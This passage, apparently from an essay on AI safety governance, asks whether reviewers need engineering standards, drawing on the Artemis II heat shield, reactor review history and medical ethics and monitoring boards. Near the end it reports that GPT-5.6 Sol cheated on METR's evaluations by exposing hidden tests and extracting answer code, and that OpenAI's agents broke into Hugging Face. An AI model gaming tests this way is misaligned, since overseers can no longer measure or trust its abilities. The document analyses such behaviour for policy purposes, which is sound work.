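NASA's investigators judged the new path using the Crack Indication Tool, a computer program that estimates when Avcoat will begin to crack under given conditions. Camarda describes it as a one-dimensional model fitted to flat samples four to six inches across, whereas the real shield is curved and 16.5 feet wide. He adds that permeability can vary a thousandfold or more within a single block, and that cracks change the permeability, which changes the pressure, which in turn affects the cracks.

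Camarda's main objection was that the tool could not predict how a crack would grow. A crack that stays small may do no harm, but one that spreads can release a chunk of the shield. He wanted a model that would calculate the heating, gas, pressure and stress together. He acknowledged that the one such analysis, attempted by a retired NASA researcher, could not predict when chunks would break off. So he had good grounds for saying that NASA did not know enough, but he had no better forecast to offer.

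Danny Olivas, another former astronaut, had served on the independent team that reviewed NASA's investigation. He agreed that the tool could not predict crack growth, but he trusted it because its results matched laboratory tests and it could reproduce the conditions that had cracked the Artemis I shield. The investigators already knew how Artemis I had turned out, so the match with laboratory tests is probably the better evidence.

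NASA's engineers also made an argument that did not depend on predicting cracks: they assumed that an entire block of Avcoat had come off and asked whether the crew would survive. According to their analysis, the carbon-fibre structure underneath would hold. This is a sensible way to deal with a known gap in a model, provided the assumed worst case really is the worst. Steve Scotti, a NASA researcher who advised the investigation, told Wattles that nobody had designed the structure as a backup and that NASA was lucky to have it. He thought the crew would be safe, but he called the risk moderate, "not low".

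### How the reviewers came to agree

Paul Hill, a former director of mission operations at NASA, led the independent review. When his team began work in April 2024, he expected to tell the engineers that their plan would never work. "I happily was surprised they had a better story," he says in *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?* (Stahl, 2026). After three months, the team agreed unanimously with NASA's account of the cause.

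Camarda's account is less reassuring. He says that one member declared early on that he would not fly on Artemis II, then changed his mind after hearing little except the programme's side. He also says that NASA gave the team no money for tests of its own, and that Hill told the team from the start that everyone would have to agree with the written report, with no dissenting opinions. This is one opponent's account, but if the rule existed, the unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks, because outsiders could not tell whether a reviewer had been persuaded or had given up arguing.

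NASA announced that the team agreed on why the last shield cracked, which is different from agreeing that people should fly. An engineer can be certain of the cause and still be quite unsure whether the next shield will crack. Olivas, who had sat on the team, had serious doubts about flying a crew until January 2026.

Olivas changed his mind at a three-hour meeting at NASA headquarters on 8 January. Isaacman, who had taken office three weeks earlier, said he wanted to hear dissenting opinions. The investigators presented their analysis, and Olivas came away satisfied that they understood when the shield might crack and what would happen if it did. He told Krishna that NASA had let him go anywhere, see anything and have independent tests done.

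Camarda, who was at the same meeting, says that Isaacman opened it by declaring the decision final. He says that he could not present his case, and that neither the review team nor NASA's engineering and safety centre presented its findings. He had one day to read the technical documents. Stahl reports that the two former astronauts who attended "appeared to accept" the decision, but Camarda made clear in his statement and his interviews afterwards that he did not accept it.

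By January 2026 the burden of proof had moved from the programme to Camarda. In 2023 the programme had to explain the damage before anyone could fly. Now Camarda had to give NASA a reason to reverse a decision it had made 13 months earlier, with the rocket almost ready. He could not have proved that the shield would fail, and he thought the crew would probably come home safely. He objected that NASA had not shown this well enough, which could change the decision only if NASA still had to prove it.

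NASA can fairly answer that it had met its burden by then, because it had delayed the mission, found a cause that even its critics accepted, changed the flight path and brought in outside reviewers. An agency could hardly launch anything if it reopened a decision whenever a qualified person was unconvinced. Somebody therefore has to decide when the burden has been met. On Artemis II, that decision fell to the leaders of the agency that wanted to fly, and mission managers approved the launch unanimously.

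### What the safe return proves

Artemis II splashed down off San Diego on 10 April 2026. That month, NASA (2026) reported that early inspections of the heat shield showed much less damage than on Artemis I. In October it reported nine spots of char loss, compared with 103 on Artemis I. Engineers are still studying samples from the shield and comparing the amount of material it lost with their predictions.

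This is evidence that the new path worked, especially since the shield was less permeable than the old one. Camarda had argued that changing the path would do little to prevent the damage, because 40 to 45 per cent of the medium and large chunks came off Artemis I during its first dip into the atmosphere, before the skip. The new path seems to have prevented most of the damage, which counts against him on this point.

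The crew's survival is only weak evidence of whether NASA was right to put people aboard. According to Scientific American's *NASA’s Artemis II moon mission engulfed by debate*, the heat-shield engineer Ed Pope put the risk of a failure between 1 in 5 and 1 in 50. Even at 1 in 5, the shield would probably hold.

If you thought before the flight that the true risk of the shield failing was equally likely to be 1 in 50 or 1 in 1,000, its success would barely change your view. The shield had a 98 per cent chance of holding in the first case and a 99.9 per cent chance in the second, so the probability that the risk had been 1 in 50 would fall only from 50 per cent to 98 ÷ (98 + 99.9), or about 49.5 per cent. Yet most people would probably find a risk of 1 in 50 far harder to justify than one of 1 in 1,000.

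The count of nine damaged spots is more informative than the crew's survival because it tests a prediction that could easily have failed. It supports NASA's account of when cracks begin, but it is much weaker evidence about what would have happened if a large crack had opened, which is what Camarda and the investigators were arguing about.

The shuttle programme shows the danger of reading too much into safe landings. In the early 1980s, by Camarda's account, NASA estimated the chance of a fatal malfunction at about 1 in 100,000 per flight. The shuttles flew 135 missions, and two ended in disaster. Before each disaster, crews had survived many flights with seal or foam problems, and NASA took those flights as reassurance. Olivas and Camarda disagreed about whether Artemis II should carry a crew, but they share this worry. "Sometimes we get lucky," Olivas told Wattles, and then "we convince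 ourselves we're better than we really are."

The same caution applies to NASA's decision to return Starliner without a crew. The capsule also landed safely, but that does not show that NASA should have put its astronauts aboard.

### How much the standards explain

According to the argument about AI safety staff, NASA engineers' binding authority comes from their standards, and the waiver rules support this. But standards are not sufficient for that authority. The debris requirement and the mishap threshold show that even a clear standard has no effect if the people with the power to apply it are unwilling to.

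It is harder to say whether standards are necessary. Starliner shows that NASA can make a binding decision against flying people without knowing what is wrong with the spacecraft. But NASA's leaders made that decision, and the argument is about independent reviewers, who have much less power. None of the four disputes clearly shows an independent engineer stopping a flight on her own authority when no requirement covered the problem. Two of them happened before NASA had warrant holders or their successors, so they cannot show what such people would have done.

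A defender of the argument can reply, largely correctly, that standards framed every one of these disputes. Engineers knew that seals should not erode, tanks should not shed foam and char should not come off in chunks, and without those expectations they might not have recognised the damage as a problem. NASA had to investigate the Artemis I heat shield for two years partly because the shield had so plainly not behaved as it was supposed to. Even the losing side in each dispute could point to a departure from the design and demand an explanation.

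Managers could argue from the standards just as the engineers could. They cited a 31-degree limit against engineers who were worried about the seals, and they treated a partly burned O-ring as evidence of a safety factor of three. Whoever had the authority to decide then chose which argument was good enough.

The reply therefore supports only a weaker claim than the original one, that standards make it easier for an engineer to raise an objection and can make the objection binding where they cover the problem. Where they don't, her objection is binding only if someone has given her the power to refuse and the project has to answer her doubts before it can proceed. Neither condition was met when Boisjoly objected to the Challenger launch.

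## Reviewers who held authority without engineering standards

NASA's disputes cannot show whether an independent reviewer needs standards, because they all concerned spacecraft with written requirements. Early American reactor safety is a better test, since the government reviewed reactors for more than twenty years before it adopted general design criteria. Medical research is another, because an ethics board can refuse a study without citing a numerical requirement that the study fails to meet.

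### Reactor trials on paper

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to run the country's nuclear programme. The Commission relied on a small committee under the physicist Edward Teller to judge the safety of its early reactors. Teller thought the nuclear industry could not be allowed to learn from accidents as other industries had. He reasoned that "the trials had to be on paper" because a mistake with a reactor could endanger a city, while a mistake in making a car might kill ten people.

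According to *Controlling the Atom*, the official history of the period (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), the committee asked designers to imagine the worst possible accident and to design equipment that would guarantee it could not happen. The committee then tried to think of something worse. If it found a plausible accident that the designers had missed, it judged their analysis inadequate. A reviewer could therefore object without citing a standard or showing that the accident was likely.

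The first engineer on the committee objected to this approach, telling Teller that safeguards should rest on experience rather than theory and that nobody could establish them for reactors this new. His objection was close to the argument about AI safety staff. He resigned after one meeting, citing the pressure of other duties, and the rest of the committee continued without him.

By 1951 the Commission required a hazards report for each planned reactor. The designers had to list every known hazard, give the experiments and assumptions behind their estimates, and describe what would happen to the people nearby if the safeguards failed. The report was much like a safety case and put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to build.

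In 1953 the Commission reorganised Teller's group into the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts that could only advise. Congress opened nuclear power to private companies the following year, and the committee began reviewing their applications too, while the commissioners decided whether to grant a licence.

*A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999* (Walker, 2000) explains that the Atomic Energy Commission had to judge each application separately, because the technology was too young for universal standards and the government wanted companies to try different designs. Harold Price, the Commission's chief regulator, told Congress in 1956 that writing comprehensive standards would be fruitless until some types of reactor had been proven. Even ordinary boilers had been in use for about a century before American engineers agreed on a code for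 them in 1915.

The experts also could not agree on the size of the risk. For a study that the Commission published in 1957, researchers asked specialists how likely a reactor was to have an accident that spread large amounts of radioactive material outside its containment building. The answers ranged from 1 in 100,000 a year to 1 in a billion, and some specialists refused to give a figure. The committee's chairman, Rogers McCullough, told Congress that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment".

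### The Fermi reactor

In January 1956 a group of companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build a reactor on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. The reactor, later named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, was a fast breeder, which makes more nuclear fuel than it uses, and would be cooled by liquid sodium. Engineers knew much less about fast breeders than about water-cooled reactors. Two months before the application, the core of the government's small experimental breeder in Idaho had partly melted during a test that went wrong in about two seconds. Under some conditions the reaction in the Idaho reactor sped up as the core got hotter, whereas in a safe reactor it should slow down.

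On 6 June the committee told the Commission that it had seen no facts or calculations showing that the Fermi reactor would be unsafe, but that it did not have enough information to be sure the reactor could run at that site without danger to the public. It wanted proof that the reaction would not speed up in the new design as it had in the Idaho reactor. It also wanted experiments to find out whether melting fuel could fall together and restart the reaction, and whether the building would contain such an accident.

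All the members agreed to this letter, though they differed over how likely the proposed experiments were to settle the matter. Harvey Brooks, the Harvard physicist who led the committee's work on fast reactors, put his own confidence at about 95 per cent and that of some colleagues as low as 50. He did not know whether the Commission should grant the permit. He thought the committee should take the most cautious position on the hazard and leave the commissioners to decide how much risk the programme was worth. The commissioners needed only a majority among themselves, whereas a NASA manager who accepts a risk still needs an engineer's approval.

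Congress was pressing the commissioners to show progress, and their chairman, Lewis Strauss, had told a congressional hearing that he would attend the groundbreaking on 8 August, although the application was still under review. The Commission's staff agreed with the committee that information was missing, but they expected the company to find it before the reactor was ready to run. At the start of August the commissioners voted three to one to issue a "conditional" construction permit. Harold Vance, who voted for it, admitted that they would not ordinarily issue a permit before reasonable safety requirements had been met, but he thought waiting might delay an important programme.

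McCullough told the committee that the Commission had not gone against its advice, because the company still needed a second licence before it could run the reactor. The permit let the company start building before anyone had answered the committee's questions.

The public learned of these doubts mainly because Thomas Murray, the commissioner who voted no, had read the committee's conclusions to Congress in June. The Commission made the committee's advice easier to ignore by keeping its letter secret. It refused to give the letter to the governor of Michigan, saying it was an internal document, and did not release it until October.

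### Standing without a veto

Congress responded in 1957. Senator Clinton Anderson, who had fallen out with Strauss, attached three reforms to an accident insurance bill that the industry badly wanted. They made the committee permanent by law, made its reports on licence applications public and required a hearing on every reactor. The Commission's managers objected that members would write less candidly if their reports were public, but they accepted the reforms to get the insurance.

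Representative Chet Holifield wanted to go further and forbid the Commission to license any reactor on which the committee had reported adversely. He said this "would give the Reactor Committee some teeth". The House rejected his amendment overwhelmingly, but the vote is weak evidence of what Congress thought of expert vetoes, because so few members took an interest that the House struggled to keep a quorum. Holifield's short amendment would have made the committee's judgement binding years before anyone could have written a design standard for it to apply.

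Meanwhile, three trade unions had challenged the Fermi permit. An appeals court set it aside in 1960, and the Supreme Court reinstated it in June 1961 by seven votes to two. Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that the Commission could postpone a definitive safety finding until the company applied to run the reactor. He reasoned that seemingly insoluble problems might be solved during construction, and he described the committee's 1956 report as "at best noncommittal" about whether the reactor would be safe.

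The unions feared that the Commission would find it hard to refuse once the company had spent heavily. Brennan answered that the law barred it from considering the money and that the company was building at its own risk. Justice William Douglas, dissenting, thought this naive. When millions have been invested, he wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". He was surely right about the pressure, and a court can't easily check whether officials have obeyed an instruction to ignore an investment.

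The ruling also shows that a regulator can hold binding authority over an immature technology without general design criteria. The Commission had none in 1961, but no company could lawfully run a reactor without its licence. The Commission had to find "reasonable assurance" that the public would be safe, and no number defined "reasonable". Archibald Cox, who argued the case for the government, had told Anderson that the Commission might make mistakes "which no one else can correct". Congress had given the binding authority to the commissioners, and the experts could only advise them.

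According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* (1962), experience with British, Soviet and American fast reactors had removed the committee's earlier reservations. It supported running the Fermi reactor at up to 1 megawatt of heat, although the company eventually wanted 200. The reviewers could change their minds in response to evidence, and they could approve a small step without approving the whole plan.

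### The accident in 1966

On 5 October 1966, parts of two fuel assemblies in the Fermi reactor overheated and melted. A piece of zirconium had come loose from a liner at the bottom of the reactor vessel, and the flowing sodium had carried it against the openings where coolant entered the fuel. The operators shut the reactor down, and no dangerous amount of radioactive material escaped from the plant.

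The liner was itself a safety measure, meant to keep melted fuel from collecting at the bottom of the vessel and restarting the reaction. Accounts of the accident generally describe it as a late addition to the design, and some say the builders added it at the committee's insistence. That is plausible, because the committee had raised this danger in 1956, but in its letter that year it asked for studies and experiments rather than a liner. The safest conclusion is that a late safety addition played a part in the accident, and that the reviewers' concern was probably one reason the builders added it.

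Critics of unaccountable reviewers can fairly use this against the committee. A reviewer who asks for more protection can create a new way for a machine to fail, and without a standard or long experience, nobody may notice. But the accident also supported Brooks's warning ten years earlier that new technologies always produce surprises, many of them "matters of apparently trivial detail". He therefore thought the lack of a prototype was the one serious safety argument against licensing the reactor. The committee was right in 1956 that too little was known about the reactor, though it did not foresee the loose piece of metal.

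### How case judgements became standards

The Atomic Energy Commission published its first draft of 27 general design criteria for nuclear plants in November 1965. According to its *Proposed Amendment to 10 CFR 50* (1967), they were largely principles that its staff had already been using to judge applications. Twenty-two organisations and individuals sent comments, and some objected that the 27 were not really criteria.

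The second draft, in 1967, had 70 criteria, and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards helped revise it. The Commission still offered the criteria only as guidance and said they added no new requirements. A company could depart from a criterion but had to justify doing so, which was already a step towards a waiver.

Then the Commission's staff negotiated. Their working paper, which survives in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) / Privacy Act (PA) Request*, lists the industry's objections and how the staff dealt with them:

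- The 1967 draft called for two independent systems for cooling the core in an emergency. Companies said that two were unnecessary, and the staff accepted one system with enough backup inside it.
- One criterion set specific temperature margins to keep the metal around the coolant from turning brittle. Reactor makers wanted to delete it, and they dropped their objection once the staff took the figures out.
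- Companies wanted to remove any requirement for electricity from outside the plant. The staff relaxed the requirement but kept it, because they thought safety depended on it.

The staff also turned the whole document from guidance for every type of reactor into minimum requirements for the most familiar type. The rule that the Atomic Energy Commission adopted in 1971, *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, contained 55 criteria. They were binding for water-cooled plants similar to those the commission had already licensed, but were still only guidance for more unusual designs, such as another fast breeder.

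One of the 55 criteria resembles a demand that the committee had made about the Fermi reactor. It requires a reactor's core to work against any rapid increase in the reaction rate. What had been a doubt about one design in 1956 was, by 1971, a rule that any reviewer could apply to a water-cooled plant. The rule may not have come from the Fermi dispute, since reactor physicists everywhere had the same worry.

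Applying most of the criteria still took a lot of judgement. The pipes and vessels that hold the coolant must have "an extremely low probability of abnormal leakage", and the core must have "appropriate margin". The Commission listed several matters for which it had not yet worked out requirements, including how much backup a safety system needs, but said companies had to deal with them anyway. A reviewer could therefore hold up an application over a problem that no criterion defined. There were also numerical limits, such as the one on the temperature of fuel cladding.

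In American nuclear power, reviewers had authority before they had standards. They wrote the standards out of their own past decisions, with the companies arguing over the wording. This history counts against the claim that reviewers get their authority from standards. It is reasonable to doubt that AI could follow the same path, because the nuclear criteria became binding only for the kind of plant that engineers had built repeatedly, and a technology that keeps changing may never give its reviewers enough similar cases.

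### The ethics board's veto

American universities and hospitals have ethics boards, called institutional review boards, that review research on people before it starts. For research that the government funds or conducts, federal rules require a board to decide whether the risks to participants are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits. The rules do not define "reasonable" with a number, and it would be hard to find one that suited both a questionnaire and a cancer drug trial.

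Under one section of those rules, 45 CFR 46.112, the institution's officials may refuse a study the board has approved, perhaps because it costs too much or would embarrass them, but they may not approve a study the board has not approved. A hospital director who badly wants the grant can ask the researchers to change their plan and send it back to the board, but he can't approve it himself.

This is a binding decision on a contested judgement. It is stronger in one respect than a NASA engineer's, because nobody higher up in the institution can reverse it. But the board can't force anyone to run a study, so the institution gives up only its power to approve one alone. The main danger is that boards will be too cautious, which may make sick people wait longer for a treatment.

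The boards are also inconsistent. In 2006 Lee Green and colleagues described seeking approval for one observational study at 43 clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They had designed it to qualify for a quick form of review. One site exempted it from review, 10 gave it the quick review, 31 insisted on a full review, and one rejected it as too risky. Approval took from 52 to 798 days. Two sites insisted on changes that increased the risk to participants.

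The study was the same everywhere, so it is difficult to defend all of those decisions. A critic of judgement without standards would predict this inconsistency, and it is a serious drawback. But the refusal still bound the site that issued it, so the boards had authority despite being inconsistent. Since 2020 the federal rules have generally required a single board to review a study that takes place at several American institutions. Researchers now get one answer, which may be the one that the strictest or the most lenient board would have given, because the change does not make any board's judgement more reliable.

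### Stopping rules fixed in advance

Large medical trials often have a second kind of reviewer, a monitoring board, which looks at the results while the trial is still running. Its members can see whether patients on the new treatment are doing better or worse than the others, which the researchers usually can't. The board has to avoid stopping the trial too late, after patients have been harmed, or too early, because of results that look good by chance.

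The more often the board checks a trial's results, the more likely it is to mistake chance for a real effect. A z-score is the difference between two groups divided by its standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation in that difference. If the treatment does nothing, a single check at the end of the trial will give a z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction about 5 per cent of the time. If the board checks five times and stops whenever the score passes that threshold, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14 per cent.

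A common solution, which Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published in 1979, is to demand much stronger evidence early on. For five equally spaced checks, the boundary at check number k is:

boundary = 2.04 × √(5 ÷ k)

| Check | Share of the data | z-score needed to stop | Chance of a score that extreme at this check if the treatment does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | about 1 in 200,000 |
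| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 4.1% |

The chance of a false alarm over all five checks is back to 5 per cent. If the score is 2.5 at the second check, a researcher who looked only once would call that a clear result, but it is below the boundary of 3.23, so the trial continues. If the score is still 2.5 at the fourth check, it has crossed the boundary, which is lower by then.

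The people running the trial agree on these numbers before they know who will benefit from them. If a company that hopes to sell the drug tried to require stronger evidence of harm after seeing bad results, or accept weaker evidence of success after seeing good ones, everyone would notice. Even with a boundary, the board has to use judgement, since it may also have to weigh side effects, missing data or news from another trial. But the people running the trial will have decided what counts as strong evidence while they could still discuss it calmly.

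However, a monitoring board usually can't stop the trial itself. It makes a recommendation to the sponsor, the company or agency responsible for the trial, and the sponsor decides, even when the results have crossed a boundary set in advance. In 2002 the board overseeing a large American trial of hormone treatment for older women recommended ending it early, after the number of breast cancers crossed such a boundary. The government institute that sponsored the trial agreed. A sponsor that ignored such advice would have to justify its decision to regulators, doctors and patients, so the advice carries great weight.

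### What gave these reviewers their power

The ethics boards are the clearest evidence that reviewers can hold binding authority without engineering standards, because a federal rule makes their refusals final and leaves the central judgement to them. The monitoring boards show that a good standard doesn't create that authority by itself. In the 1950s, the reactor committee had considerable influence but neither a standard nor a veto.

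| | Reactor committee | Ethics board | Trial monitoring board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of power | The Commission, then a 1957 law | Federal rules | The trial's own plan, usually agreed with the sponsor |
| Scope | Advice on each reactor | Can refuse a study | Advice on one trial |
| Review | Commissioners decided, but reports became public in 1957 | Officials can't approve what the board has not | The sponsor usually decides |
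| Consistency | One committee judged each design separately | Boards treated the same study very differently | The boundary is fixed before the results are known |
| Main error | Missing a surprise, or adding one | Blocking or delaying useful research | Stopping on a lucky run, or too late to prevent harm |

All of these reviewers made mistakes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *A Compilation of Reports of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards 1957-1984* (1985) collected more than 1,000 of the committee's reports. David Ward, then the committee's chairman, wrote in the foreword that a few "may have been unwise". Outsiders could also make that judgement because the reports were public.

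A private AI company differs importantly from each of these settings. The reactor committee advised a government body that could refuse to license other people's reactors, whereas an AI company's safety staff advise their employer about its own product. The committee's independence was imperfect, since McCullough worked full-time for the Commission for about a year while still chairman, which some members disliked. But after 1957 the Commission would have needed Congress's approval to abolish the committee, while an AI company can reorganise its safety team whenever it likes.

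Ethics boards look more like an AI company's internal reviewers, because many of their members work for the institution that wants to do the research. They are protected because their veto comes from a rule that the institution did not write and can't repeal. A company that gave its reviewers the same veto in its own policy could remove it in the next version.

Monitoring boards depend less on the law than on agreement about what to measure. A clinical trial has a comparison group and a short list of outcomes, such as deaths or strokes, that everybody agrees are important before the first patient enrols. An AI company could fix a threshold in advance just as firmly, but if its experts disagree about whether the test measures the danger at all, they will argue about what it means when a model crosses that threshold.

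## What frontier AI has in place of engineering standards

An engineer can refuse a weak spacecraft fitting because other people have already set a limit, agreed how to measure the fitting against it, required a margin and named who may grant an exception. Governments, standards bodies and AI companies have settled some of these points for frontier AI in published documents, so the claim that the field has no equivalent standards needs to be checked for each point.

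### What the existing documents settle

The companies' capability thresholds come closest to a stated limit. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Nobody can measure such harm before a model's release, so the framework also describes abilities that could lead to it. In the April 2025 edition, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, roughly, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A reviewer still has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how good the defences must be.

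Even a threshold this loose can affect a company's decisions. In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical level, and its AI agents had recently broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI applied its strictest controls to Astra and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It took these steps because Astra might have crossed the threshold, although it had no measurement of how far.

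*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison by the AI-testing nonprofit METR, found that companies' policies also commonly include conditions for halting development. The same policies allow for updates as the companies learn more, which is sensible in a young field. But a company can therefore change an inconvenient threshold by publishing a new version, without needing a waiver.

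The European Union has done the most to establish safety margins. Its code of practice for general-purpose models, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The safety section covers the most capable models, and a developer that signs it must define levels of risk in measurable terms, decide which levels it will accept, and leave a safety margin for weak tests, gains in ability after testing, and safeguards that fail. The developer chooses the levels, and the margin only has to be appropriate, though the Commission's AI Office can challenge the developer's choices.

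The code is firmer about timetables. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed under the EU rules to consider, at least every six months, whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating.

EU law also provides for harmonised standards, technical rules that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the law. Developers of general-purpose models may rely on the code until such a standard exists for them. When OpenAI (2026) explained in May how its practices fitted European law, it compared them with the code.

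ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, and outside bodies can certify companies against it. The organisation must assign responsibilities, assess risks, keep records, audit itself and correct what it finds, but it sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. If it leaves out a control listed in the standard's annex, it must write down why. This resembles a waiver, except that the organisation grants it to itself. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists ISO 42001 among the standards that inform the company's approach. A certificate can show that a company has a process for making decisions about its models, but it doesn't give a reviewer criteria for deciding about any particular model.

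Official American guidance also doesn't set a limit on risk. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is voluntary advice on identifying, measuring and managing risks, and it explicitly does not prescribe how much risk to tolerate. A centre within NIST tests frontier models, but there is no public threshold that they have to meet. According to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If that is right, the government is holding American developers to a limit it hasn't published.

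The rules that most resemble engineering standards are about containing models. Help Net Security reports that when OpenAI's monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm and are supposed to pause the activity if they can't. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) also says that the company considers it responsible to train frontier models with no live internet access. An inspector could check either rule without knowing what the model can do, and the 30-minute rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue the activity.

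| | Stated limit | Agreed measurement | Required margin | Who grants exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company thresholds | Yes, mostly in words | Each company picks its tests | At the company's discretion | The company |
| EU code of practice | Each developer sets its own | Each developer picks, within general rules | Yes, but of no set size | The developer judges, and the AI Office can object |
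| ISO/IEC 42001 | None on what a model can do | None for models | None | The organisation, with written reasons |
| NIST's framework | None | Advice only | None | Nobody needs one |
| OpenAI's containment rules | Yes | Mostly by inspection | None stated | OpenAI |

The premise that frontier AI has no codified engineering standards is too strong if it covers everything AI developers do. A safety reviewer at OpenAI who found a training cluster connected to the internet could point to a rule, much as a NASA engineer can. The premise holds up far better for what a model can do, which is the subject of most arguments about a release.

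### A 40-hour limit for GPT-5.6 Sol

A regulator trying to supply the missing number could set a limit on the 50 per cent time horizon, which METR uses to track how capable models are. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long people would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running. A hypothetical rule might bar companies from releasing a model with a horizon above 40 hours, about a working week, unless they add stronger safeguards. The measurements that follow are real.

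METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than it had with any public model in the same test setup (METR, 2026). In one task, the model slipped code that revealed the hidden tests into its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer. METR normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gave the model a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

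The margin formula for the spacecraft fitting works here if the limit takes the place of the fitting's strength and the measured horizon takes the place of the load:

| How METR treats cheating | Time horizon | Margin with a safety factor of 1 | Factor of 2 | Factor of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | +2.54 | +0.77 | −0.12 |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | −0.44 | −0.72 | −0.86 |
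| As success | Over 270 hours | −0.85 or worse | −0.93 or worse | −0.96 or worse |

With a safety factor of 1 or 2, the scoring rule alone decides whether the model passes. The manager and the reviewer could agree about everything the model did and still get opposite answers. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares this to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds when you are barefoot and over 3,000 when you put on boots. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, far more than the factors of 1.4 or 1.5 that spacecraft engineers use.

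Statistical uncertainty makes the problem worse. METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for the 11.3-hour estimate runs from 5 to 40 hours, so its upper end falls exactly on the limit. Engineers use the pessimistic end of the range when they calculate a fitting's allowable load. Doing the same here would leave no margin, and the model would fail with any safety factor above 1. The interval for the 71-hour estimate runs from 13 to 11,400 hours, so the model could be well within the limit or at 285 times the limit.

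A regulator could write METR's usual scoring rule into the standard, and GPT-5.6 Sol would then pass with a factor of 1 or 2. The limit on the temperature of nuclear fuel cladding shows that a standard can rest on an agreed calculation even when experts dispute its inputs. But a reviewer would struggle to hold a company to METR's result, because METR says that none of its three numbers is a robust measurement of the model's abilities.

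Under the usual rule, if a model cheats on a long task that it could have solved honestly, METR records a failure and the model's horizon goes down. More cheating would therefore make the model look safer on a test meant to catch dangerous ability.

More long tasks and better defences against cheating would narrow the range. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set to 228 in January, the number of tasks that would take a person eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. Even so, excluding the attempts in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

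METR still concluded, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. That judgement seems reasonable, but someone could reject it without having to account for a failed calculation.

### What would have to bear the load

Even a perfect measurement of time horizons would not make 40 hours an engineering limit. A fitting's strength and its load are both forces, and a laboratory can test the fitting until it breaks, but there is no equivalent failure at 40 hours. Justifying that number would require showing that models above it can do a particular harm that models below it cannot, and that existing safeguards would not prevent that harm.

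A closer comparison treats the safeguards as the load-bearing part. Their capacity could be the hours skilled testers need to get past a model's refusals and filters, and the load could be the most hours a real attacker is likely to spend. Suppose testers need 60 hours and the company expects attackers to give up after 20. With a safety factor of 2, the margin is 60 ÷ (2 × 20) − 1, or +0.5. If testers needed only 30 hours, the margin would be −0.25, and a product manager would have to explain the shortfall.

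This is closer to what a NASA engineer has, and a company could start doing it now. The weak point is the load, because people who attack software adapt to its defences, whereas a rocket's vibration does not increase when somebody strengthens a fitting. An attacker who has failed for 20 hours may carry on for another 20, perhaps with help from a second AI model. One who succeeds can publish the method, and then the next attacker needs only minutes.

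The safety factor would also need a basis. In structural engineering it reflects long experience of how much loads and materials vary. For an AI model it would have to cover abilities that testers failed to draw out and improvements that users make after release with better tools. No factor can cover failures that nobody thought to test for, because it only scales the scores from existing tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving a few employees a model built for long tasks and seeing failures that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests.

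### Making the case for a model

A safety case is meant to avoid the need for a fixed rule for everything. British industries adopted the method partly because companies had been able to follow every design rule without asking whether the whole system was safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) sketches how the method could work for an AI model, in enough detail to work through.

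The developer first defines the scope, which in this sketch is a model that anyone with a free account can use, while an AI assistant watches for misuse and alerts staff. The case allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and tools, and for a certain amount of extra training. If the model exceeds this allowance, the developer must write a new case. The allowance is probably the closest thing in the AI literature to a safety factor, although it has no agreed size.

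The objective in the sketch is to keep the yearly chance that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths below 1 in 10 million.

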